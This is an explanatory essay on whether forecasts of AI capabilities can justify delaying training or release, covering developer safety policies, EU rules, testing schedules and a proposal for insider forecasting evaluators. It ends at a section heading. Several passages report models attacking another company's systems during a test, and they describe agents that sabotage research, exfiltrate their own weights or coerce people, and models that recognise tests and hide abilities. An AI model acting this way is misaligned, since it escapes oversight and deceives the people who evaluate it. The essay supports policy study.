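# Can forecasts of AI capabilities be reliable enough to hold back training and release?

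## What a capability forecast is and where it could hold back a model

A capability forecast is a stated prediction of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model will be able to do, made before anyone has seen the model do it. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the computation for one leading model already costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, so developers have a commercial reason to predict what a model will be able to do before they pay for it. Some newer proposals would also have developers act on forecasts of dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, by delaying training, adding safeguards or withholding the model before anyone has observed the ability. People disagree about whether forecasts are accurate enough for that, and about when in a model's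 development the decision should be made.

### The stages of a model's life

Bengio and colleagues describe six stages of development, from data collection to monitoring after release. Five points matter for holding a model back: the plan, pretraining, post-training, use inside the company, and release. At each, a developer or regulator could set up a gate, a decision point where work goes ahead only if some condition holds.

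Before a training run begins, there is no model to examine, but the company already knows some things about it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists them: the expected dates, the amount of computation, and the makeup of the training data, such as how much biological sequence data it contains. By combining this information with comparisons to its earlier models, the company can estimate how capable the new model will be and whether it will come near a level the company regards as dangerous. Raw computation understates the step from one model to the next, because researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Forecasters therefore often use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Bengio and colleagues estimate that computation in the largest training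 runs grows about fivefold a year and that better algorithms add a two- to sixfold gain, so effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recently delayed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. In an Associated Press story that WPXI ran as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident or concern prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." He spoke of the security and alignment (behaviour in line with human intent) that the next generation would require, but the Associated Press reported no prediction of what the model would be able to do. The case is therefore better evidence that a company can hold back training than that it can use a forecast to decide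 when to do so.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text and code, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Meanwhile, engineers track the loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average error of the model's next-token predictions on data kept out of training. A lower loss is better. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reported losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent on average (a geometric average). One recent OpenAI model reached a loss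 of 0.76, which means about 47 per cent.

Engineers also save and can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model made during training. A gate during pretraining could therefore be set at a checkpoint or at a chosen value of the loss. Belfield wanted companies to tell governments how they would monitor a training run, because even careful predictions based on computation and data can turn out wrong.

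Post-training follows pretraining, and it shapes and extends what the model can do. Fine-tuning trains the model further on selected examples, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good outputs and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training. This makes a model's loss a less reliable guide to its ability. Pachocki acknowledged that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without changing its loss. Gates have begun to appear at this stage too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model.

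The next decision is whether the company's own staff may use the model, since harm can start before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass a safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. Internal use also matters because staff use the newest model to build its successor. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may be used this way. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself. The delay would give human researchers time to study the new model first.

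Release is the last and most familiar point at which a model can be held back. The company has a finished model with safeguards in place and can still decide not to publish it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, it has no later chance to act, because anyone can then remove the safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) summarizes Amodei's proposed legislation as requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release.

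### Forecasts, evaluations and real dangers

A capability forecast predicts what a future model, or a later state of an existing one, will be able to do, while an evaluation tests a model as it is now. For example, running a training checkpoint through a set of hacking tasks is an evaluation, and predicting the finished model's score is a forecast. Most decisions about whether to proceed with training or release rely on both, but they rely less on forecasts as development proceeds.

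| Gate | What the developer can examine | What it still has to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Earlier models; planned computation and data | Every ability of the new model |
| During pretraining | Loss and checkpoints | The finished base model and the effect of post-training |
| During post-training | The base model and later checkpoints | The effect of the training that remains |
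| Before internal use | A nearly finished model | What staff will get out of it with new tools and updates |
| Before release | The finished model and its safeguards | What outsiders will get out of it |

The last row is there because an evaluation can underestimate a model. To bring out what a model can do, testers have to prompt it well, give it tools and sometimes fine-tune it, which is called elicitation. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky pointed out that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it under different prompts or with better tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes a low score harder to trust. An evaluation can also overestimate a model that has memorised similar tasks from its training data and would fail on new ones.

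Many forecasts predict a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with scored answers. Others predict its task horizon, the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A gate, however, is meant to guard against what people could do in the world with the model's help or what the model could do if it escaped human control. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 90 per cent on a programming benchmark but may still be unable to build working software. They judge that real-world effects would remain highly uncertain even if benchmark performance were easy to predict. A forecaster who wants to warn of a danger therefore has to predict the score and also correctly judge what it implies about real-world harm.

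### If-then commitments

The usual way to connect a measured or predicted ability to a decision is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place or work stops. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the promise takes effect. The first companies published such policies in late 2023, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

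Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes in detail the danger of a model that can replace an expert adviser in guiding a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice has perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its interactive advice would give such a person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. The company may then offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot do both must not offer or keep the model.

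Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has crossed this threshold, because it would mean asking volunteers to build and release a weapon. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes or, more often, written questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on the easy questions probably cannot manage the real task, but a good result is ambiguous. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues recount, tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. These companies acted before anyone had demonstrated that the models could do so. OpenAI's early policy went further, at least on paper, by tying stronger security to levels of risk that its models had reached "(or are forecasted to reach)", as quoted by Karnofsky.

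Suppose a company that has made such a promise scores its models from 0 to 100 on questions about laboratory work, and its experts place the capability threshold at 80. Strong safeguards take a while to build, so the company starts preparing at a warning level of 60. The distance between the two levels, called the margin, is 20 points. In March the current model scores 62 and the company begins to prepare. In September its next model scores 83. The lead time, from the warning to the crossing of the threshold, was six months. Whether that is enough depends on how long the safeguards take to build.

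Suppose the company also issued a forecast in March for the September model. If the forecast was 70 and the model crossed the threshold of 80, the forecast was a miss. If the forecast was 85 and the model scored only 72, it was a false alarm. False alarms are hard to count because a company that believes the forecast and cancels the run never learns what the model would have scored. The margin between the warning level of 60 and the threshold protects the company only if a model scores within it before a later model crosses the threshold. If the March model had scored 40 and the September model 83, the company would have had no lead time.

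Anthropic's earlier policy left the size of the margin to judgement. According to a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company could deploy or store a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had crossed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Abilities are hard to forecast because they don't grow as predictably as loss falls. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave an early account of why. When developers increase computation, data and model size together, loss falls along a power law. In its simplest form this is L = a × C<sup>−b</sup>, where L is the loss, C is the computation, and a and b are constants that researchers can estimate from smaller runs. Every tenfold increase in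 computation cuts the loss by the same percentage. The fit held across several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations. Still, no mathematical guarantee extends the curve beyond the scales that researchers have measured, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cautions.

Particular skills were harder to predict than loss. Ganguli and colleagues cited three-digit addition in GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (another word for weights) got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. On a broad test of knowledge with four answer options, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed below 30 per cent, little better than guessing, while the full model with 280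 billion reached 60 per cent. This sudden appearance in larger models of a measured ability that smaller ones do not show is called emergence. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Loss is an average over an enormous range of predictions, and any one skill accounts for only a small part of them. Some of these jumps look more gradual under finer scoring, and researchers still argue about how many would remain.

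Recent models show the same pattern at much higher levels of ability. Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would arrive at which loss, even though his company, OpenAI, has the data. One OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, one after another. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68, but says that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is an unusual capability forecast because it gives a fairly exact range of loss without identifying the capabilities.

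A forecaster who knew exactly which loss was dangerous could still be wrong about the year a model would reach it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation nonprofit METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted OpenAI's figures against release dates. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and computation. Evidently, loss can fall smoothly as computation increases even when its yearly rate of decline changes sharply.

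People who look at this evidence have come to three broad views. Some think forecasts, though flawed, are good enough to decide on before training starts, and that waiting for proof would take too long. Others would mostly set prediction aside and test models often, with a margin wide enough to detect a dangerous ability while it is still developing. A third group would base the decision on something else, because they think neither forecasts nor tests are reliable enough.

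## The case for deciding on a forecast before training

The argument for acting on a forecast starts from the harm a model can do while it is still inside the company. METR described this risk in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). Most company safety policies at the time relied on testing models before public release. Makers of cars and toys also test their products before selling them, and METR thought this approach suited products that mainly endanger their buyers. But a powerful model can harm people who have never used it, even before its release.

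A criminal group or a foreign government could steal the weights and run the model without safeguards. An employee could misuse it in secret. An AI agent, a model that operates software on its own to carry out tasks, could pursue goals that nobody gave it. It might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR thought agents could do such things even during training or fine-tuning. OpenAI's models have since attacked Hugging Face's systems during a test, with no outside customer involved. That episode supports a gate before testing and internal use more directly than one before training.

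Theft is the main reason to make the decision before training rather than waiting until release. METR called training "much less reversible" than release or internal use. A company can end the risks from those uses by withdrawing a model from its public service or stopping its staff from using it, but the weights still exist and can be stolen. The company could delete them, but it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, and deleting them wouldn't remove a copy that had already been stolen.

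Some safeguards take a long time to build. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that measures such as hardened security "require adequate lead time to implement". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers to adapt, requires some safeguards earlier than others. One of its thresholds is a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a developer must have security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. It can leave identity checks on users, monitoring for misuse and training the model to refuse harmful requests until just before it offers the model to outsiders.

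If the security has to be ready before the model exists, the company must decide when to start building it from a forecast or from warning signs in an earlier model. METR therefore advised developers to forecast what future models will be able to do and "avoid developing models that their mitigations cannot safely handle", though it still regarded testing before release as necessary. AIGI (2025), an AI governance initiative at Oxford University, similarly concluded in its summary of an expert meeting that developers should place a model in a risk tier repeatedly, starting before pretraining with an estimate of its abilities.

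One way around this argument is to start the run, test checkpoints often and stop if a dangerous ability begins to appear. This works if the ability develops slowly enough for the tests to catch it and the company is willing to stop. Stopping halfway may be harder than delaying the start, since the company has already paid for much of the run and its chips may stand idle while engineers build the missing safeguards.

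A company could instead protect every training run as if it would produce a dangerous model, and then it wouldn't need to forecast theft risk. But this would hinder research. OpenAI listed what hardened security might involve, including limiting access to a short list of named people and restricting who may know the company's algorithmic secrets. Few companies would want to work like that all the time. A forecast would let them reserve the most burdensome precautions for the runs that need them.

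### Forecasts in OpenAI's policies

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. It rated each model with and without safeguards. The phrase "(or are forecasted to reach)", which Karnofsky quoted from the security rule, also appeared in the rules on release and further development.

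If OpenAI forecast a high rating in any area, it would harden its security by the time a model reached that level, and it would not release the model until safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to medium. If it forecast a critical rating, it would have safeguards ready by the time the model reached that level, to keep the remaining risk at high or below. Read literally, "by the time" means that a forecast set a deadline for the safeguards, and work could continue in the meantime.

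An example in the same document was stricter. Staff discover a much better way of prompting models and, using updated scaling estimates, project that a model still in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. They ask for a fast-track decision. The company's Safety Advisory Group and chief executive accept the forecast, and OpenAI stops training and developing the model until it has safeguards in place. This is very close to what advocates of forecasting want, because nobody in the example has seen the dangerous ability. But the forecast is easier than one made before training begins, because the company can base it on the discovery and a run already under way.

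The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels and kept the High and Critical thresholds. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It keeps the forecast wording only for Critical, requiring extra safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" that level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. For both thresholds, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross one, without waiting for a formal finding. Based on forecasts, it can also apply the framework's tests and rules to a checkpoint during training.

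The 2025 version also commits OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. Together, the two provisions suggest that a forecast of Critical might also require a halt, since the model would need safeguards that OpenAI had not yet defined. But OpenAI tied the halt to a model having the ability and did not say what a forecast alone would require.

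OpenAI did not say in either version how probable a crossing must be before it counts as forecast. A company that thinks a model has a 20 per cent chance of becoming Critical could reasonably say that it had or had not forecast the crossing. OpenAI has sometimes avoided the question by assuming the worst. In December 2025, it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, after its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). More recently, OpenAI has proposed limits on pretraining loss.

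### The European duty to estimate

The European Union has gone further and asked developers for dates. The AI Act, its main law on AI, places extra obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a way to meet them. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained.

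Companies that sign must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous ability, with at least one of them higher than the model has reached. For each risk, they must then estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that reaches a higher tier than any of their existing models. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A company may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made jointly with other developers, but it must justify the result and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

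METR turned this duty into a form with blanks. The developer fills in the probability that it will pass its highest cyber tier within a certain number of months, and the dates by which it thinks there is a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of having done so. Asking for all three dates is useful because they can lead to different decisions. Suppose the better security takes nine months to build, and a company puts the 10 per cent date six months away and the 50 per cent date 18 months away. If it plans by the 50 per cent date, it can wait nine months before it starts building, but if it plans by the 10 per cent date, it should have started three months ago.

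The code does not make permission to proceed depend on the estimate itself. Signatories may proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the model's risks acceptable. If it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, they must act before proceeding. This condition requires a forecast, but of the risks of the model under assessment, while the estimated dates concern a future model that crosses the next tier. A signatory that expected its next model to cross a tier would have to report this and describe the safeguards needed. Whether it would also have to delay the start of training depends on how early the EU's AI Office, which oversees these companies, thinks the assessment of a new model should begin.

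The code does create some pressure for accuracy. When signatories decide how large a safety margin to leave, they must consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which could reasonably include their own past forecasts. For each model they report on, they must also describe how they intend to develop it over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in ability. The public will see little of this, because only the AI Office gets the full framework. Companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps with assessing or reducing the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary, describes its risk tiers but gives no dates for reaching the next ones, so outside researchers can't check whether OpenAI's estimates turn out to be right.

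### Abaluck's proposal for forecasters inside the companies

Under both the OpenAI and the EU rules, the company makes the forecast that could hold back its own product. The economist Jason Abaluck wants to remove that responsibility from the company. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), he argues that companies do not bear all the harm from the risks they create. He also doubts that testing existing abilities is enough, because a model may become dangerous in an ability that nobody is measuring. "Regulation needs to kick in before dangerous capabilities are demonstrated," he writes.

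Under his proposal, a government agency or an outside body builds several forecasting systems, called evaluators, on leading AI models from different sources. The evaluators get read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. They run in a secure environment with no outgoing network connection, so that one company's model can't send out another's secrets. They produce only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

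Each evaluator separately estimates how likely certain events are within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company follows its current plans. The questions must be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In Abaluck's example, the evaluators suppose that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger protections against biological misuse. They then estimate the chance that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident anywhere kills at least a million people, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

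A rule fixed in advance combines the answers into one figure, for example by taking the highest. If that figure passes a set level, the regulator pauses further development of leading models and human auditors investigate. The pause ends when the evaluators' estimate of the danger if development resumes has stayed lower for a fixed period. Companies that hide information would face fines, the loss of permission to train or release models, and possibly criminal charges.

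These estimates are about harm itself, so a regulator would not have to work out what a benchmark score of 85 means for the chance of an attack. The evaluators would still have to make that judgement, and outsiders might find it hard to inspect. The example covers only what happens after release, so it leaves out theft or misuse while the model is still inside the company. But Abaluck wants developers to obtain authorisation for training runs above a certain level of forecast risk. For that, the evaluators would need to forecast what happens if a run goes ahead, such as the chance that someone steals the resulting weights within a year.

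The most serious objection is that nobody knows whether the evaluators could predict disasters well, since disasters are rare and mostly without precedent. Abaluck accepts this and proposes to test the evaluators first on things that happen often. They would predict the release dates of new models, the benchmark scores of unreleased ones, smaller security incidents and the results of persuasion tests. Regulators would compare their accuracy with that of prediction markets and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. Until the evaluators matched the superforecasters, regulators would also collect the superforecasters' predictions, though less often.

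Abaluck offers some evidence that AI forecasters are improving. He found that on ForecastBench, a test made up of questions about future events, the best models of 2025 and 2026 had better Brier scores than those of 2024. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The newer models were about level with the median member of the public and still behind superforecasters. People answered the questions only in July 2024, so he had to compare them with the newer models indirectly, through older models that had answered both sets of questions.

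Success at forecasting frequent events would be good evidence that an evaluator understands AI development and uses its inside information, but much weaker evidence that it can forecast rare events. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 per cent and an evaluator puts it at 0.1 per cent, the tenfold error worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.009<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.00008. The gap between two ordinary models in Abaluck's data was 0.015, more than 180 times as large. It would take about 300 independent cases without a disaster before anyone could be reasonably confident that the chance was below 1 per cent.

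Using forecasts to trigger pauses makes them even harder to check. A forecast of what will happen if a company releases a model can be scored only if the company releases it. If a high estimate leads to a pause, nobody learns whether the estimate was right, so most of the dangerous releases on the evaluators' record would be ones they had considered safe.

How much this matters depends on the probability at which the regulator would act, which Abaluck leaves open. He considers a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year clearly high enough for immediate action, and at that level an evaluator could be wrong by a few percentage points and still be useful. But he acknowledges that a much smaller risk could justify a shutdown. If regulators acted at 0.1 per cent, they would be relying on differences in probability that his tests on frequent events could not check.

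## The case for testing often instead of forecasting

Many people who want developers to hold back dangerous models would rather have companies test often than depend on predictions of rare disasters. A company would measure its models at short intervals and act when a result came close to a capability threshold, so nobody would have to predict far ahead. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) argued for regular tests because it is so hard to predict when a model will acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously gain a power such as supersonic speed. A carmaker there would learn little from the industry's average progress and would have to test every model.

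METR turned this idea into a request to companies in early 2023, with advice from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others. Each developer had to say which specific abilities it would be unprepared to handle safely today if its models showed them, according to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by METR's policy director. The answers become the thresholds in the developer's if-then commitments.

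Painter likes this arrangement because people can agree to it while disagreeing about how fast AI will advance. Someone who thinks dangerous abilities are decades away gives up little by agreeing, because they expect the tests to find nothing and the company to need no extra safeguards, while someone who expects those abilities next year also expects the safeguards next year. Karnofsky called if-then commitments an appealing compromise for the same reason in his Carnegie Endowment primer.

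Forecasts are still useful, but mainly for planning. Karnofsky suggested that a company could turn its internal predictions into a schedule for hiring and for building safeguards. If a dangerous ability arrives a year earlier than the company planned, a test detects it, and the company loses time and money while it pauses to finish the safeguards. If the company had relied on the same forecast to decide whether to train the model, it would have gone ahead without the necessary security. The case for testing therefore depends heavily on the company actually pausing when a test detects a dangerous ability.

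### Tripwires and limit evals

A company also has to decide what to test for. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capability thresholds, which it calls tripwires. Two are guiding a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon and helping a moderately resourced state make far more damaging ones. Two others are greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws. The remaining two are making professional persuasion much cheaper for the effect it achieves and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

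He looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He left out risks that a company could remove quickly and cheaply, because it can do so without waiting for a test. He also favoured abilities that might appear fairly soon, although he called predicting this "a fraught exercise". The list therefore rests on a rough forecast, and frequent testing can easily miss an ability that nobody thought to include.

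Karnofsky also worried that once models did well on the easy questions companies were using, the results would be ambiguous. He proposed that developers define "limit evals," the hardest tests they could in principle run within about a year. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help with a real attack, but no practical test could then determine whether it was. Karnofsky thought the company should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model had crossed the threshold and add the costly safeguards.

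Limit evals are slow and expensive, so a company could hardly run them every few months. But a team can design cheaper tests around any task that a model would have to master before it could pass the limit eval. Karnofsky's primer describes one way to find such tasks. Novices attempt laboratory work, and some can message a human expert who plays the part of a future AI model. Researchers see which steps the novices fail and where the expert's help matters most. They can then turn the conversations into questions for real models, such as asking them to diagnose a problem from a photograph of a participant's work. This lets a company prepare a test before any model can pass it.

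Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes measuring the steps that lead to a dangerous ability. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, defines a precursory capability as a skill a model needs to perform some more dangerous action. Apollo would arrange these skills on a scale from basic abilities up to unacceptable ones. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about a precursory capability as soon as they identified it, before releasing the model, and the institutes would alert one another. Developers could also attach safeguards to individual steps.

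Testing often for a capability's prerequisites would give testers more chances to notice progress, and a finding at one company could warn another whose next tests were months away. This works only if researchers know the prerequisites and models acquire them over several rounds of testing. If a model gained most of them between two rounds, testers would get no extra warning.

### How often developers promised to test

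Anthropic (2023) published the first detailed testing schedule in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company recognised that it could overshoot a threshold, because companies train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take time. It therefore designed its tests to give a warning somewhat below each threshold and promised to repeat them whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

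If a model triggered a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the model had already passed the threshold, it would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them.

The three-month interval lasted about a year. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that in 2024 it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Staff had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, so the company extended the interval to six months in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) to spare them from rushing. The change improved each round of tests but allowed more post-training progress to build up between rounds.

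| Version | What prompts tests or a review | Time allowed and margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A fourfold rise in effective compute; every three months | A sixfold margin in effective compute, as a target |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute since the last full assessment; six months of post-training progress | Tests and decision ideally within about a month; margin left to judgement |
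| 3.4, July 2026 | A public risk report every three to six months; a separate analysis for a significantly more capable public release | 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that an internal model may pose significantly greater risks |

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders, calls for testing after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months, the same triggers as in Anthropic's 2024 policy. If a company can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts further development of leading models.

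Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, reorganised it around public goals for safety work and regular risk reports. Anthropic kept capability thresholds and still tests its models, but the timing rules in the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), do not mention a multiple of effective compute. Anthropic also changed what happens after a bad result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

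Anthropic now recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry but does not promise to meet all of them alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. It remains free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so. But a warning from a test no longer obliges it to pause, which removes much of the safety advantage that testing had over forecasting.

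### The assumption of gradual growth

Even a company that keeps its promise to pause has to forecast that no model will go from clearly safe to dangerous between two rounds of tests. In the earlier example, where the warning level is 60 and the capability threshold is 80, this means a model's score must not rise by more than 20 points between rounds.

The same condition applies to effective compute. Let k be the largest growth in effective compute between two rounds of tests, and d the further growth while staff run the tests and decide what to do. Let M be the margin, expressed as the number of times by which effective compute must grow to take a model from the warning level to the capability threshold. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level in one round. By the time the company acts on the next round, effective compute has grown by k × d. The company is safe only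 if

k × d < M.

Anthropic's original figures were k = 4 and M = 6, so d had to stay below 1.5. Suppose a training run will use 12 times the effective compute of the last tested model, spread evenly over 90 days. It reaches four times that model's effective compute on day 30 and six times on day 45, which gives testers 15 days, about half the time Anthropic later allowed for a full assessment. The company can test earlier or pause the run while it waits for results, but pausing leaves expensive chips idle.

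M is much harder to know. A company can choose when to test and measure how much computation it has used, but nobody knows how much more it would take to reach a dangerous ability until some model gets there. Anthropic found this when it reviewed its first year under the policy. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and "rough predictions". It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary".

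Other parts of these policies contain forecasts. In 2023 Anthropic promised to forecast each model's abilities before training, but only to inform executives and the board. In 2024 it made informal forecasts part of every full assessment, covering how much further training and better elicitation might improve the results before the next one. METR's template goes further and requires a written argument, approved by an outside body, that the next increase in scale will not take a model past a threshold for which the company lacks safeguards. These forecasts cover only one step and start from a model that testers can examine. They should therefore be easier than predicting a dangerous ability several generations ahead, but a company still has to get them right.

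GPT-3's addition scores illustrate the difficulty. One version got 8 per cent of sums right, and another, about 13 times as large, got 80 per cent. If computation grew in proportion to size, a rule requiring a test at every fourfold increase in computation would have required at least one test between them. The published scores don't show whether an intermediate model would have got 10 per cent of the sums right or 50, and only the second result would have given a company useful warning.

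Testing more often helps if a dangerous ability develops gradually over several tests. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that higher levels of danger might call for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Its 2024 policy allowed the official in charge to limit training to less than a fourfold increase when a model was just below a threshold. But even a doubling can be too large a gap between tests if the warning comes only shortly before the dangerous ability.

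### Whether the tests can keep up

Companies that test often must keep finding tasks that their models cannot do. METR spent months building RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks meant to take human experts a full working day. Painter reported that language models did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. He expected models might soon master tasks of that length, which would make it harder to argue that a model was safe because it lacked the necessary skills. By February 2026, Anthropic found that "confidently ruling out" its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that the assessment was more subjective than it wanted.

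Karnofsky's reply is to move to harder tests and finally to limit evals. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic could also treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it could not show otherwise. This is cautious, but as the tests saturate, more models will need the strongest safeguards, whether or not they are dangerous. Painter suggested preparing for safety arguments based on monitoring and control of models, and perhaps using incident reports or measures of use as triggers. These would keep working after a test had become too easy, though a company that waited for incidents would act later than one that could still rely on tests.

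More worryingly, a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Anthropic raised this in 2023 as a problem for later generations of models, and acknowledged in its 2026 policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Developers already try to prevent some false reassurance by removing a model's safety training before the test, or by fine-tuning it to attempt harmful tasks. These methods address a model that refuses to answer, but it is less clear that they would work on one that deliberately performs badly. Forecasters who extrapolate from earlier models' scores face the same problem, because hidden abilities would make those scores too low as well.

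Frequent testing is also difficult because fine-tuning a model and trying many ways to elicit an ability takes weeks, and leading developers now often release models only weeks apart. If every release needed a full assessment, staff would either delay releases or cut corners on the tests. The usual answer is to run quick tests on every model and fully assess only those that have improved enough. Anthropic's 2024 policy compared each model with the last one that had received a full assessment, so that a series of small improvements would not be missed. If three successive models after that one each had 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would have about 4.9 times as much as the fully assessed model and would trigger a new assessment.

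This works less well for post-training. Anthropic's 2023 policy proposed tracking effective compute through measures such as loss, but Pachocki pointed out that loss does not change when a model learns to reason step by step. In 2024 the company turned to performance on relevant tasks during pretraining. It still had no reliable way to measure the combined effect of later fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools, so it counted those gains in months. If post-training progress speeds up, six months will bring a larger rise in ability than before, and the company may not discover this until the next round of tests.

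## The case against resting the decision on either

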